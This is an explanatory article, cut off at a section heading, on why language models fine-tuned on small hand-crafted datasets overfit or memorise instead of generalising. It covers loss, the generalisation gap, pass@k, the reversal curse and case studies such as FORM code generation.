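# Overfitting when language models are fine-tuned on small hand-crafted datasets

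## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to memorise instead of generalise?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set the weights by pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the weights so that the model gives each actual next token a higher probability. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning continues training the base model on a much smaller set of examples from one domain or task. It is the most common way to adapt a model to a programming language that was rare in its pretraining text.

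A model fine-tuned on a small dataset can overfit, which means it gets steadily better at the examples in the set without getting better at anything else. Sometimes it gets worse at everything else. Overfitting is easier to observe in code, because a compiler and a few tests can check whether a function works, and in machine-checked proofs, where a proof verifier can do the same.

### Fine-tuning and its loss

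In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs an input with the output the developer wants. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue the pattern with more questions, about Germany and then Italy, but after SFT it answers "Paris". For code, the input is usually a problem description and the output is a working function.

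Pretraining and SFT minimise the same quantity, the cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, reduce it to a simple recipe: at each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take its negative logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, and 0.01 costs 4.6. The loss for a text is the average over its T predictions:

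L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

SFT usually changes which tokens count. Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026), in *Selective Left-Shift*, fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B, to write Julia, a language for scientific computing, and Ballerina, a language for network services. They ignored the tokens of the problem description and counted only those of the solution. With x for a problem and y for its solution, the loss over the dataset is:

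L(SFT) = −Σ over pairs (x, y) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This formula does not measure whether the function runs. A wrong index that breaks the program adds the same amount to the loss as an odd variable name to which the model gave the same probability. Many different functions can solve the same problem, but the loss can reach zero only if the model assigns probability 1 to the exact wording the author chose. Driving the training loss low enough therefore makes the model recite the training examples, though it may also learn a general rule for writing such functions along the way.

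Training software processes the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. Samaraweera and colleagues ran four epochs over fewer than 1,000 examples per language, so the model trained on every solution four times.

### Why hand-crafted datasets are small

A hand-crafted dataset, whose examples people write or select one by one, typically holds between a few dozen and a few thousand examples, largely because making them takes so much expert time. Samaraweera and colleagues translated 159 problems by hand to build a test set for the programming language Ballerina. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which covers the niche language Pharo, describes making language-specific tests as labour-intensive but critical. Prose is no less laborious, and a manually curated 2025 dataset of invented news stories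 contains 75 articles.

For a new or obscure programming language, there may be little data to select from. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) reports that a search of public GitHub repositories yielded 13,534 functions in Gleam and 2,444 in MoonBit, both young languages. CuTeDSL, a specialised language for programming graphics chips, has even less. *Evolutionary Context Search for Skill Acquisition* (2026) got 117 training examples from 62 source files and 12 tutorial notebooks in its documentation, and 24 of those examples had to be cut short because they were too long. Julia has more than CuTeDSL, with 10,800 samples in a large public code collection, but the same collection has 3.2 million for Python.

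Popular tools can also lack training data. Millions of people write Excel formulas, but *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages* (McKenna, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of that work sits in private company spreadsheets, and that public examples combining a table, a question and a human-written formula are rare. Proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, are scarce too. Because of shortages like these, many teams now have models write the training examples.

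### The generalisation gap

Anyone who fine-tunes a model needs at least two sets of examples besides the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose the number of epochs, the learning rate, and which saved version of the model to keep. They use the held-out set, or test set, only to measure performance after making those choices. *Performance Analysis*, a university course page, warns that a developer who keeps tuning the model to improve a poor test score has turned the test set into a second validation set and no longer has an independent estimate of performance.

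The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus held-out accuracy. A model that solves 95% of its training problems and 40% of the held-out ones has a gap of 55 points. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* defines overfitting as a large gap, which works well enough for a model trained from scratch but can mislead for a fine-tuned model, because the base model already had some ability. Suppose the base model solved 30% of both sets. Fine-tuning has then created the 55-point gap, but it has also made the model ten points better at new problems. If the held-out score had been 25% instead, the gap would be 70 points and the model would be five points worse at new problems than before fine-tuning. The definition given above, improvement on the training examples with no improvement or a loss on new ones, is therefore more useful for small datasets. Testing for it also requires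 the base model's held-out score. On simple Julia problems, Samaraweera and colleagues report held-out scores of 44.0% for the base model and 57.9% after SFT, which is a gain on new problems whatever the training accuracy was.

The same comparison works with loss in place of accuracy. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on documents about invented events, mixed with ordinary web text. At first, the loss fell on both the training and validation documents. Then the training loss kept falling towards zero while the validation loss began to rise. Further training stops helping with new text at the point where the validation loss is lowest.

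All of this depends on the held-out set being new. Jurafsky and Martin describe data contamination, or leakage, in which test questions end up in the training data and the score overstates ability. With a fine-tuned model, this can happen during pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Samaraweera and colleagues stayed with Qwen3-8B partly because stronger models, with their later training cutoffs, were more likely to have been trained on the test problems.

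### Two things people call memorisation

In the narrow sense, a model has memorised a passage if it can recite it. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training sequence and has it produce the next 50, always choosing the most probable token. If all 50 match, the sequence counts as memorised verbatim. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) reports results from this test on a model with 1.4 billion weights after one epoch over a million sequences. The share it could recite ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.59% for company emails, with code at 2.56%.

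Those numbers are low, but we probably can't infer much from them about hand-crafted sets. Training once on each of a million sequences is very different from training ten times on each of two hundred, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues call repetition the most widely confirmed cause of verbatim recall. The test also needs passages of at least 100 tokens, and many hand-written functions are shorter than that. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) surveys looser definitions, some of which accept approximate matches or compare losses instead of strings.

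In the broader sense, a model memorises when it learns a surface pattern that happened to accompany the right answers in training, perhaps a stock opening line or a familiar set of names, and reproduces it where it doesn't belong. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) observed this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, where a fine-tuned model always preferred the celebrity names that had been answers in training, whatever the question was.

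A fine-tuned model can memorise training examples verbatim without overfitting, and it can overfit without memorising them. For example, a training set might contain a hundred Julia functions by an author who likes digit puzzles, so every function that takes an integer begins by converting it to a string of digits. Of two models fine-tuned on this set, the first can complete the function sum_of_digits token for token from its opening half, but it also writes a correct primality test when asked. It has memorised the function without overfitting. The second model cannot recite any of the functions, because it always changes a variable name or swaps two lines. But when asked for a primality test, it converts the integer to a string and starts inspecting the digits. This model has overfitted and fails its user, but a recitation test would not detect the problem.

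Kirchenbauer and colleagues found some of this separation in practice. They trained models on their invented events, written up either as terse fact sheets or as varied documents such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. On the fact sheets, the training loss fell almost straight to zero, the validation loss rose almost at once, and the models improved least on questions about the events. On the varied documents, both losses fell together for a while, well before the models could recite everything. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't clean, because there were far fewer fact sheets and so the models cycled through them faster. The models also improved somewhat on questions about events missing from the training documents, which suggests that they had absorbed the style of the material as well as its facts.

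Researchers disagree about whether verbatim memorisation harms generalisation. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites work that ties stronger memorisation to weaker generalisation, and other work that considers memorisation important for rare cases. Both could easily be true for a niche programming language. A model has to memorise that Julia counts array positions from 1 and how its sorting function takes its arguments, because general knowledge of programming wouldn't supply those details. But it shouldn't pick up a fondness for digits from the dataset's author.

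### How new is an unseen function?

Some held-out problems differ more from the training examples than others, and a score means little unless the reader knows how much they differ. The mildest test asks the model to use a function it saw in training on a new input. McKenna and colleagues prepared their models for this by demonstrating each Excel function on many different tables. The aim was that a model that had learned MATCH, which finds the position of an item in a list, from a table of Olympic medals could also use it on other tables.

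The next step is to write a new function of a known kind, such as one that multiplies a number's digits after training on sum_of_digits. The parts are familiar and only their combination is new. A near-copy with different variable names does not count, so the more careful studies search for such copies. For the Gleam and MoonBit datasets, one of the researchers checked the suspicious matches by hand.

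When a model fine-tuned on a hundred digit puzzles is asked for a new kind of function, such as a primality test, it needs a method that its training set didn't contain. In the programming language Ballerina, SFT raised the score of Samaraweera and colleagues' model from 4.4% to 56.0% on simple problems, but only from 2.9% to 9.9% on problems from programming contests. The contest problems are also much harder, so this comparison can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

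The border between known and new kinds of example is partly a matter of judgement, but researchers who work with tiny artificial languages can draw it exactly. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), for example, trains on programs of one to four lines and tests on programs of five, or tests on programs that apply operations in an order not used in training. Changing the proportions of different programs can matter too. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a model trained on one mix of programs solved 30.5% of test programs from the same mix and about 10% from differently weighted mixes. A model trained on a broader mix solved about 19% on all of them.

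The case furthest from the training data is a function in an unfamiliar project or library, where the code must call other functions that the model has never seen. A model may fail here without having overfitted, simply because it lacks information. The Pharo study found that including related code from the same project in the input helped at this level, and that adding randomly chosen code from the project helped less.

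### Counting correct answers with pass@k

Researchers often score generated text by its resemblance to a reference answer. This works poorly for code, because very different functions can do the same job, and especially poorly for detecting overfitting, because memorisation produces outputs that resemble known solutions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that the resemblance scores of correct and incorrect functions overlapped heavily. They ran the code against tests instead. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 problems, which they wrote by hand because the public code in the training data already contained solutions to many existing problems.

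Since a model can give a different output each time, the measure has to say how many attempts it allows. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Drawing exactly k outputs and checking them gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, so the fraction is the share of all possible draws of k outputs that contain only failures. Say that 3 of 10 outputs pass the tests. For k = 1, pass@k is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible draws contain only failures, so pass@k is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. If the model fails all ten attempts at a second problem, that problem scores 0, and pass@5 over the two problems is about 0.46. Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@k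 directly from the success rate is biased and, averaged over many runs, gives too low a result. In this example, that shortcut gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or 0.83, for the first problem. Their formula is still in standard use, for instance in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), and it also works for proofs, with the verifier in place of the tests.

Pass@k scores can change a great deal with k, the number of attempts per problem. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best sampling temperature, which controls how much the outputs vary, also depended on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A generalisation gap computed from pass@1 on one side and pass@10 on the other would be meaningless, and so would a comparison between two fine-tuned models at different values of k.

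## Why does a model trained on few examples fail to learn the general rule?

When a model overfits a small hand-crafted dataset, the problem usually starts with the examples. They may fit a narrower rule than the one their author had in mind, and they leave out much of what the model will need later. Developers also train the model on the same few examples many times, which makes the overfitting worse.

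### Examples that fit more than one rule

The hundred Julia functions by the author who likes digit puzzles fit at least two rules. One is to solve whatever problem the description states, and the other is to convert the integer to a string of digits before solving it. No example contradicts either rule. But a model that follows the general rule spreads its probability over the many ways a function can begin, while a model that follows the narrow rule can put nearly all of it on the conversion line, so it gets a lower loss on every example. Training therefore pushes the model towards the wrong rule until some example breaks the pattern.

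*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) starts from the problem that a few labelled examples may not distinguish the intended rule from a misleading one, even when a person could state the difference in a sentence.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write programs in a small language for transforming coloured grids. The language has 119 built-in operations, and the base model could not use it at all. Each prompt showed three input grids with their outputs, and the model had to write a program that also worked on 22 other grids. The training set contained 450 single-operation programs and 100 that combined operations in two steps.

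The researchers then varied whether those 100 examples required two steps. Some programs written as two steps are equivalent to one. For example, flipping a grid top to bottom and then left to right is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Other programs need both steps, but one of them has no visible effect on the three grids in the prompt, such as mirroring when every grid is symmetrical.

When Ma and Anand removed both kinds of shortcut, the model solved 18.3% of 500 new two-step tasks at pass@64. (This average omits one of seven runs, in which training failed; with it, the figure is 16.4%.) With genuine two-step programs but carelessly chosen grids, the model solved 6.9%. When a one-step program could do the job, it solved less than 1%, however they chose the grids. All these runs used the same number of examples. When they replaced some of the examples without shortcuts with ones that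 had them, the score fell gradually, to 15.1% with a tenth replaced, 11.4% with a quarter and about 1% with all of them.

More examples also helped, as long as they were the right kind. The two-step score rose from zero with no two-step examples to 33.6% with 250.

The effect was much weaker in ordinary English. Ma and Anand also trained a model on 500 questions that need facts from two passages and, separately, on 500 that seem to need both but can be answered from one. On new questions that needed both passages, the scores were 0.791 after the first training set and 0.752 after the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model already knew a good deal about answering questions, so it probably depended less on the examples. A niche programming language falls between ordinary English and the grids, and the rarer the language, the closer it is to the grids.

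A model can also learn an irrelevant detail as part of the rule. *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (Chiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with an invented village called Macondo. Each of its 500 villagers has between one and five children, and the training set has one sentence per child, such as "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery". The test sentences drop the clause about where the parent used to live but describe the same families, so a model that had learned who is whose parent should do equally well on them.

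GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, did not learn the general rule when trained for 50 epochs on the 1,500 sentences. It did best on the test sentences after about 11 epochs, when it typically gave an only child's name a probability of 0.39. A perfect model would give 1. For villagers with two children, it gave each name about 0.075, where a perfect model would give 0.5. After about 43 epochs, the probability for these names had fallen to about 0.025.

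The gap between the two groups suggests that the model learned to rely on the clause, which helps predict the next word even though it has nothing to do with parenthood. If one sentence about a villager mentions her university and leads to Bryant, and another mentions her employer and leads to Hayward, the model can use the clause to predict which name comes next. It can drive the training loss to zero by learning those links, but they are useless once the clause is removed.

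Chiang and colleagues saw the same failure in Mistral 7B, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo on a question-and-answer version of the village. They suggested that it may be a fundamental limitation of language model training. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a handful of models, none newer than 2023, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age. Any dataset in which each fact or technique appears only once, in one setting, makes the failure more likely.

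### Features the dataset never contains

A model can't learn a feature from examples that don't contain it, however well chosen they are, and it is easy to underestimate how much a small dataset leaves out. Suppose a share p of all functions in a language use some feature, such as a particular way of handling errors. If someone draws n functions at random, the probability that none of them uses it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 0.5% of functions use the feature, a set of 200 has about a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. For a set of 1,000, the chance is under 1%.

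The chance of missing a feature altogether changes quickly with both numbers:

| Share of functions using the feature | 50 examples | 200 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A programming language has many rare features. If it has a hundred of them, each in 0.5% of functions, a random training set of 200 functions will lack about 37, while a set of 1,000 will usually lack one or none. Appearing once is not much better than being absent, and each of these features has only a 26% chance of appearing more than once in the set of 200. Combinations of more common features can also be missing. Two features that each occur in 5% of functions, independently of each other, occur together in 0.25%, so a random set of 200 has a 61% chance of containing no function that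 uses both.

All this assumes independent random draws, which hand-crafted examples are not. An author who knows the language can include rare features on purpose, so 200 examples may cover more than 1,000 random ones would. But an author who favours certain problems or copies functions from a single project will do worse than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out what the model learned in pretraining. A feature missing from the fine-tuning set does little harm if the model already knows it, so gaps hurt most in languages with little public code, which tend to be the ones that need hand-written data.

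When a base model lacks some knowledge, training on related examples works less well than training on examples of that knowledge. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) tests code models on library functions that are new or have recently changed. When the prompt contained no documentation, models did better after training on the tested function than after training on other new functions. This advantage remained when the comparison included only functions newer than each model's training data or release.

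In the grid experiments, Ma and Anand found that success varied widely with the last operation in the program. The model solved 69% of tasks that ended in making a blank canvas and none that ended in cropping, although the training data always included examples of single operations. It had learned to combine operations only partly and unevenly.

The model generalized less well to programs of a different length. After training on 250 two-step programs, it solved 33.6% of new two-step tasks but only 2.2% of three-step ones. Transfer from longer to shorter programs was slightly better. After training on 250 three-step programs, the model solved 6.0% of two-step tasks, perhaps because every three-step program contains a two-step one.

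### Conclusions the dataset implies but never states

A dataset may leave out facts that a person would infer from the ones it includes. For example, a person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can say who directed it, but a language model that learned the fact through training often can't.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that each linked a name to a description, with 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model correctly answered 96.7% of questions that gave the description and asked for the name. When the name came first, it correctly answered 50.0% of questions that gave the name and asked for the description. In both cases, accuracy fell to about zero when the questions reversed the training order, and the model gave the right name no more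 probability than a random one. Increasing the training set from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not help. Neither did adding other facts stated in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts are reversible.

The same models could do the logic. GPT-4 could reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt, so the failure lies in what the model stores during training.

Lampinen and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either by fine-tuning or by putting the training set into the prompt, which is called in-context learning. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents into the prompt because the model did worse with very long prompts. The facts were all invented, and before fine-tuning the model scored about as well as guessing on the simpler tests.

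Besides Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, they built three datasets of facts:

- A hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with ten different opening phrases. The test asks the model to choose between the correct reversal and its opposite.
- 69 syllogisms, for example "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test asks which of six statements about troff and yomp follows.
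- A whole invented world of 110 categories, which copies the structure of real animals and objects but replaces every noun, verb and adjective with a made-up word. The model reads about it in 2,200 short articles, and the tests cover rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories. For a held-out category the articles state a single fact, the larger group it belongs to, and the model has to infer everything else.

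In-context learning was nearly perfect at reversals about the celebrities, while plain fine-tuning scored near zero. In-context learning was also ahead on the nonsense comparisons, but by less. Its advantage seems to depend on familiar words, since its score also fell sharply when the celebrities' names were replaced with nonsense.

Fine-tuning did better than guessing on the syllogisms, possibly because word association would also suggest some of the valid conclusions. For example, "All X include Z" sounds right after "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z". In-context learning did much better here too.

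The reversal curse was only partial in the invented world, where fine-tuning alone produced more correct reversals than chance would. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the other articles gave the model another way to infer the reversals. For example, a model that hasn't read that eagles are birds may still have read that eagles have wings. A model may therefore generalise better from facts that support one another than from the same number of isolated facts.

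The held-out categories remained hard, and in-context learning brought minimal gains on them. This limits how much of the problem can be blamed on fine-tuning. When the model has only one fact about a category, it must connect that fact to everything known about the parent group, with no other cue to help. It mostly couldn't do that even with the articles in its context.

The researchers then had a language model write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that linked one document to the rest, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on celebrity reversals rose to about the level of in-context learning. On the invented world, this augmented fine-tuning often beat in-context learning, and it helped even with rephrased questions about facts stated in training. The added text contained no new information about the invented facts, but fine-tuning could use the existing information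 only when it was spelled out.

It is less clear how much of this applies to procedures, which are closer to what a programmer wants a model to learn. Lampinen and colleagues ran a preliminary test with "derivatoids", an invented operation that resembles taking a derivative. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin into a made-up function called meep. A product u × v becomes v × u plus the product of the transformed u and the transformed v. So 35ˣ × sin(x) becomes sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x).

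One study fine-tuned models on some pairings, such as exponentials with polynomials, and tested them on others. Fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning when there were only a few examples, but it improved as the number grew. Surprisingly, the models scored about as well on new pairings of familiar parts as on new examples of the pairings in training.

This result is more encouraging than the one for three-step grid programs, but the two don't really conflict, because a new pairing of the same length differs less from the training examples than a longer program does. The score may also overstate the model's performance, because ROUGE-L measures resemblance to the correct answer, so a formula with one wrong exponent still gets most of the credit.

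Augmentation helped less here. With eight training examples, scores improved when a short program added a line before each answer naming the types of function involved. Putting the same line after the answer didn't help, and neither did lines written by a language model, although the researchers hadn't tuned its prompt. The benefit probably came from the model naming the types before it answered. If so, the extra text improved how the model worked through a problem but had little effect on what it had stored.

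All of these experiments used one family of models, but the reversal result has held up in others. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that Gemma-3 4B still scored near 0% on reversals after standard fine-tuning. Training the model to produce a complete fact from a version with some words blanked out raised accuracy to 45.0% on the fictional celebrities, but to only 16.7% on the nonsense comparisons. Accuracy went back to zero if the name that the reversed question would ask for was never blanked out.

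In the trained models, the representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the offset between them from the offset between two unrelated facts. This suggests that the models had stored them as two separate facts. The classifier could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated link may exist.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely.

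Supervised fine-tuning on code also trains in one direction, from description to function, because the usual loss is computed only on the function. The reversal results give little reason to expect that a model trained this way will get better at explaining what a function does.

### What repeated passes teach

A dataset of 200 examples in batches of eight gives 25 training steps per epoch, so developers train for several epochs, and what the model learns changes as the examples repeat. Suppose one example is a function of 60 tokens. After a few epochs, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the 50 tokens that follow from the problem and the programming language's grammar, and 0.5 to each of the ten that reflect the author's taste, such as variable names. The 50 tokens then contribute about 0.5 to the total loss and the ten contribute about 6.9. More than nine-tenths of the remaining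 loss therefore comes from the tokens that reflect the author's taste, and the easiest way to reduce it is to memorize this author's choices.

*TRAP* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned models memorise private data, also describes a model first learning what the examples share and then, if training continues, what is specific to each. Its experiments use a rule to assign a "portal number" to each of a set of invented dossiers. The dossiers stay the same while the rule gets harder, from a small lookup table to complicated modular arithmetic.

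With the easy rule, the model learned to derive the numbers within a few epochs and memorised almost nothing before validation loss reached its lowest point. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorised more the longer training continued past that point, and it memorised most with the hardest rule. So a model may recite memorised examples partly because it can't learn a rule from them, either because there are too few or because the rule is too obscure.

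After a single pass over a million sequences, as the previous section reported, Borkar and colleagues found that a model could recite between 0.015% and 4.6% of them, depending on the domain. To count only what fine-tuning had caused, the researchers excluded sequences that the base model could already recite. (Training code that the base model already knows by heart causes a separate difficulty, the memorisation barrier.)

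Their main finding is that the base model is enough to predict which sequences will be memorised. For every sequence, they measured how compressible the text is, how low a probability the base model gives it, and how much the loss on it drops after one training step on that sequence alone. They then used one fine-tuning run to train a classifier to predict memorisation from these measurements. Given one memorised sequence and one that wasn't, the classifier ranked the memorised one higher at least 90% of the time in most settings. It also worked on domains and model families it had not been trained on.

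Memorised sequences also shared far more text with the rest of the fine-tuning data than comparable unmemorised sequences did. Such overlap is common in hand-crafted datasets, where one author reuses the same openings and idioms.

Borkar and colleagues then removed the 10% of sequences that the classifier ranked as most at risk of being memorised and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model again. The memorisation rate fell from 3.72% to 1.87% for code and from 0.86% to 0.01% for mathematical web pages. Removing a random 10% barely changed either rate. Held-out performance changed little. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on five standard benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points. Performance might have improved if memorisation had been holding back generalisation, but so few sequences were memorised to begin with that there was little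 room for improvement.

Larger models memorised more. Across five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the memorisation rate grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the domain. For code, a model with ten times as many weights memorised about 2.7 times as much. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only five sizes, and the plausible range of the exponent for code is 0.15 to 0.72.

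None of these single-epoch rates carries over to many epochs on a few hundred examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), how well models predicted the tokens of their training examples depended on the number of epochs, not on whether there were 200 examples or 3,200. After 16 epochs, their predictions were almost perfect.

The same study is also the best evidence that repetition isn't always harmful. Training repeatedly on a small set of long worked solutions gave better results than training once on a larger set, even though validation loss rose substantially, which would usually count as overfitting. One explanation the study offers is that repeated passes bring out abilities the base model already had. Models also seem to need repetition to learn to stop, since those trained for a single epoch did not reliably end their answers, even with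 51,200 examples.

Validation loss can rise while the model's answers remain good, because a model that assigns very high probability to one author's phrasing will assign low probability to another author's solution, yet may still solve the problem in its own way. According to the study, a model loses some general ability through this kind of fine-tuning, and training for many epochs on a small dataset is a particular risk.

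Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept their invented events to 5% of each batch, because at 50% and 100% the models seemed to memorise the documents verbatim without generalising first. Even at 5%, the models did their useful learning within the first five epochs, and further passes led them to recite the documents.

When their results are compared across datasets, verbatim memorisation predicted a failure to generalise, as the terse fact sheets showed. Across models the relationship was reversed, since the larger models fitted the training documents faster and also gained more on the questions. So a developer can't conclude much from the fact that a model recites its training set.

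The models improved nearly as much on questions about unseen events as on questions about the events they had trained on. Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 30.5% to 43.4% on unseen events and from 31.9% to 45.3% on trained events, so almost all of the gain came from something other than learning the facts. Part of it came from a flaw in the test. The answer "Western and Eastern" appeared by mistake as a wrong option in nearly a third of the questions, and the model learned to avoid it. Of the questions about unseen events that the model newly got right, 30% were ones where it had previously chosen that answer.

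## How does the failure show up in held-out correctness results?

Developers usually infer that a fine-tuned model has learned the wrong rule from its training loss, its validation loss, and the share of held-out problems it solves. In a clear case of overfitting, training loss keeps falling while pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts, stops rising or drops. Many cases are less clear because validation loss and pass@k can move in opposite directions, and a program can run without doing what the user asked for.

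### When loss and correctness disagree

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 coding examples for ten epochs and tested it on HumanEval during training. Perplexity on the reference solutions, which rises and falls with the loss, rose throughout, from 1.66 before fine-tuning to 1.82 after two epochs and 4.08 after ten. But the share of problems solved also rose, from 37.8% to 47.0% in the first two epochs, and then stayed between 48% and 51%. Stopping training when perplexity first rose would have missed most of the improvement in problems solved.

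The same thing seemed to happen with only 300 training examples on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 40.5, while accuracy stayed between 22% and 25% from the second epoch on. But GPQA questions normally come with four options, so this accuracy may be no better than guessing.

Longer training did lower accuracy on less familiar problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems close to the training data, a mathematics model scored 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten. On six less familiar sets, its average fell from 60.2% to 58.1%, and on one of them, a set of science and engineering questions, it fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. The model trained for ten epochs also lost more accuracy when the researchers put a harmless opening sentence before the answer.

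The overfitted model also solved fewer questions than the model trained for three epochs when each had three or more tries per question, because its answers varied less. Pass@1 can therefore hold steady while pass@10 falls.

Pass@10 gives a model that succeeds once in ten attempts the same credit as one that succeeds every time. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) therefore uses a stricter version, which counts a problem as solved only if at least m of the k outputs are correct. After ordinary fine-tuning on code, the score dropped sharply as m increased, and with ten attempts most outputs were wrong.

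Fine-tuning can leave a model worse than it started. In *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), several fine-tuning methods left a code model with 3 billion weights noticeably below its original HumanEval score, even though the training set was not small, at 80,000 examples. The problem was less consistent in a version with 7 billion weights. A developer would need the base model's score to know that the training had done harm.

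### A physics language, with two training sets

FORM is a language that particle physicists use to manipulate algebraic expressions with millions or even billions of terms. It has few users and little public code. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) gave 100 open-ended FORM tasks to a range of open-weight models with up to 756 billion weights. Without documentation, none of them wrote a program that ran. They did better on self-contained problems closer to ordinary symbolic programming, where the best model passed 46.9%. Chargeishvili left out proprietary models such as GPT and Claude, partly because of the cost, so the result doesn't cover every leading model.

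Chargeishvili then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on two different training sets:

- The narrow set had 2,465 programs for fully specified tasks, in which the instruction names the exact symbols and operations to use.
- The mixed set had 4,633 examples. It contained the same 2,465 programs, 1,050 open-ended ones, 43 programs from a FORM tutorial, and 1,075 questions and answers about the language.

Language models wrote most of these examples. Chargeishvili ran the fully specified programs through FORM and discarded those that failed or gave trivial output. A second model then checked that each program matched its instruction. So the narrow set isn't hand-crafted, but like many hand-crafted sets, it has the weakness of containing only one kind of task.

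Both models were trained for five epochs with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the base model's weights fixed. In the test, they had one attempt per task and no documentation, while the larger models had a 6,000-character guide to the syntax.

| Test | A task counts as passed if | Narrow model | Mixed model | Best larger model, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 664 fully specified tasks | the output matches exactly | 96.1% | 97.7% | 75.5% |
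| 100 open-ended instructions | the program runs | 29.0% | 83.0% | 65.0% |
| 44 tutorial tasks | the program runs | 22.7% | 43.2% | 54.5% |
| 32 complex, multi-step tasks | a judge model finds every requirement met | shown only in a chart | 56.2% | 65.6% |

The two fine-tuned models score almost the same on tasks like those in the narrow set, but they differ by 54 points on the open-ended instructions. If Chargeishvili had tested only the narrow tasks, the results would have given little reason to collect the other 2,168 examples.

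The mixed set was nearly twice as large, so size might explain the difference. Chargeishvili checked this by training on parts of the mixed set and testing on an earlier version of the open-ended tasks. Training on a quarter of the set (1,158 examples) gave 76.2%, half (2,316 examples) gave 83.2%, and the whole set gave 84.2%. Training on the narrow set, which had slightly more examples than half the mixed set, gave 26.7%. This is the most persuasive result in the study because it suggests that variety, not size, caused the difference.

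Chargeishvili's description of narrow training as destroying the model's ability to handle open-ended instructions seems too strong, since the base model scored 0% on those tasks and the narrow model 29%. The narrow model had learned some FORM that carried over to new kinds of task, though much less than the mixed model had. With the syntax guide in the prompt, the narrow model rose from 29% to 62%, the base model from 0% to 34%, and the mixed model from 83% to 88%. A good part of what the narrow model lacked was probably knowledge of the language, which a few pages of documentation could supply.

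The mixed model lost little general ability, dropping 2.6 points on a broad knowledge test, 1.5 on GSM8K and 0.6 on HumanEval. A developer who monitored only these tests would not have noticed any weakness in FORM.

### Why the lower validation loss meant nothing

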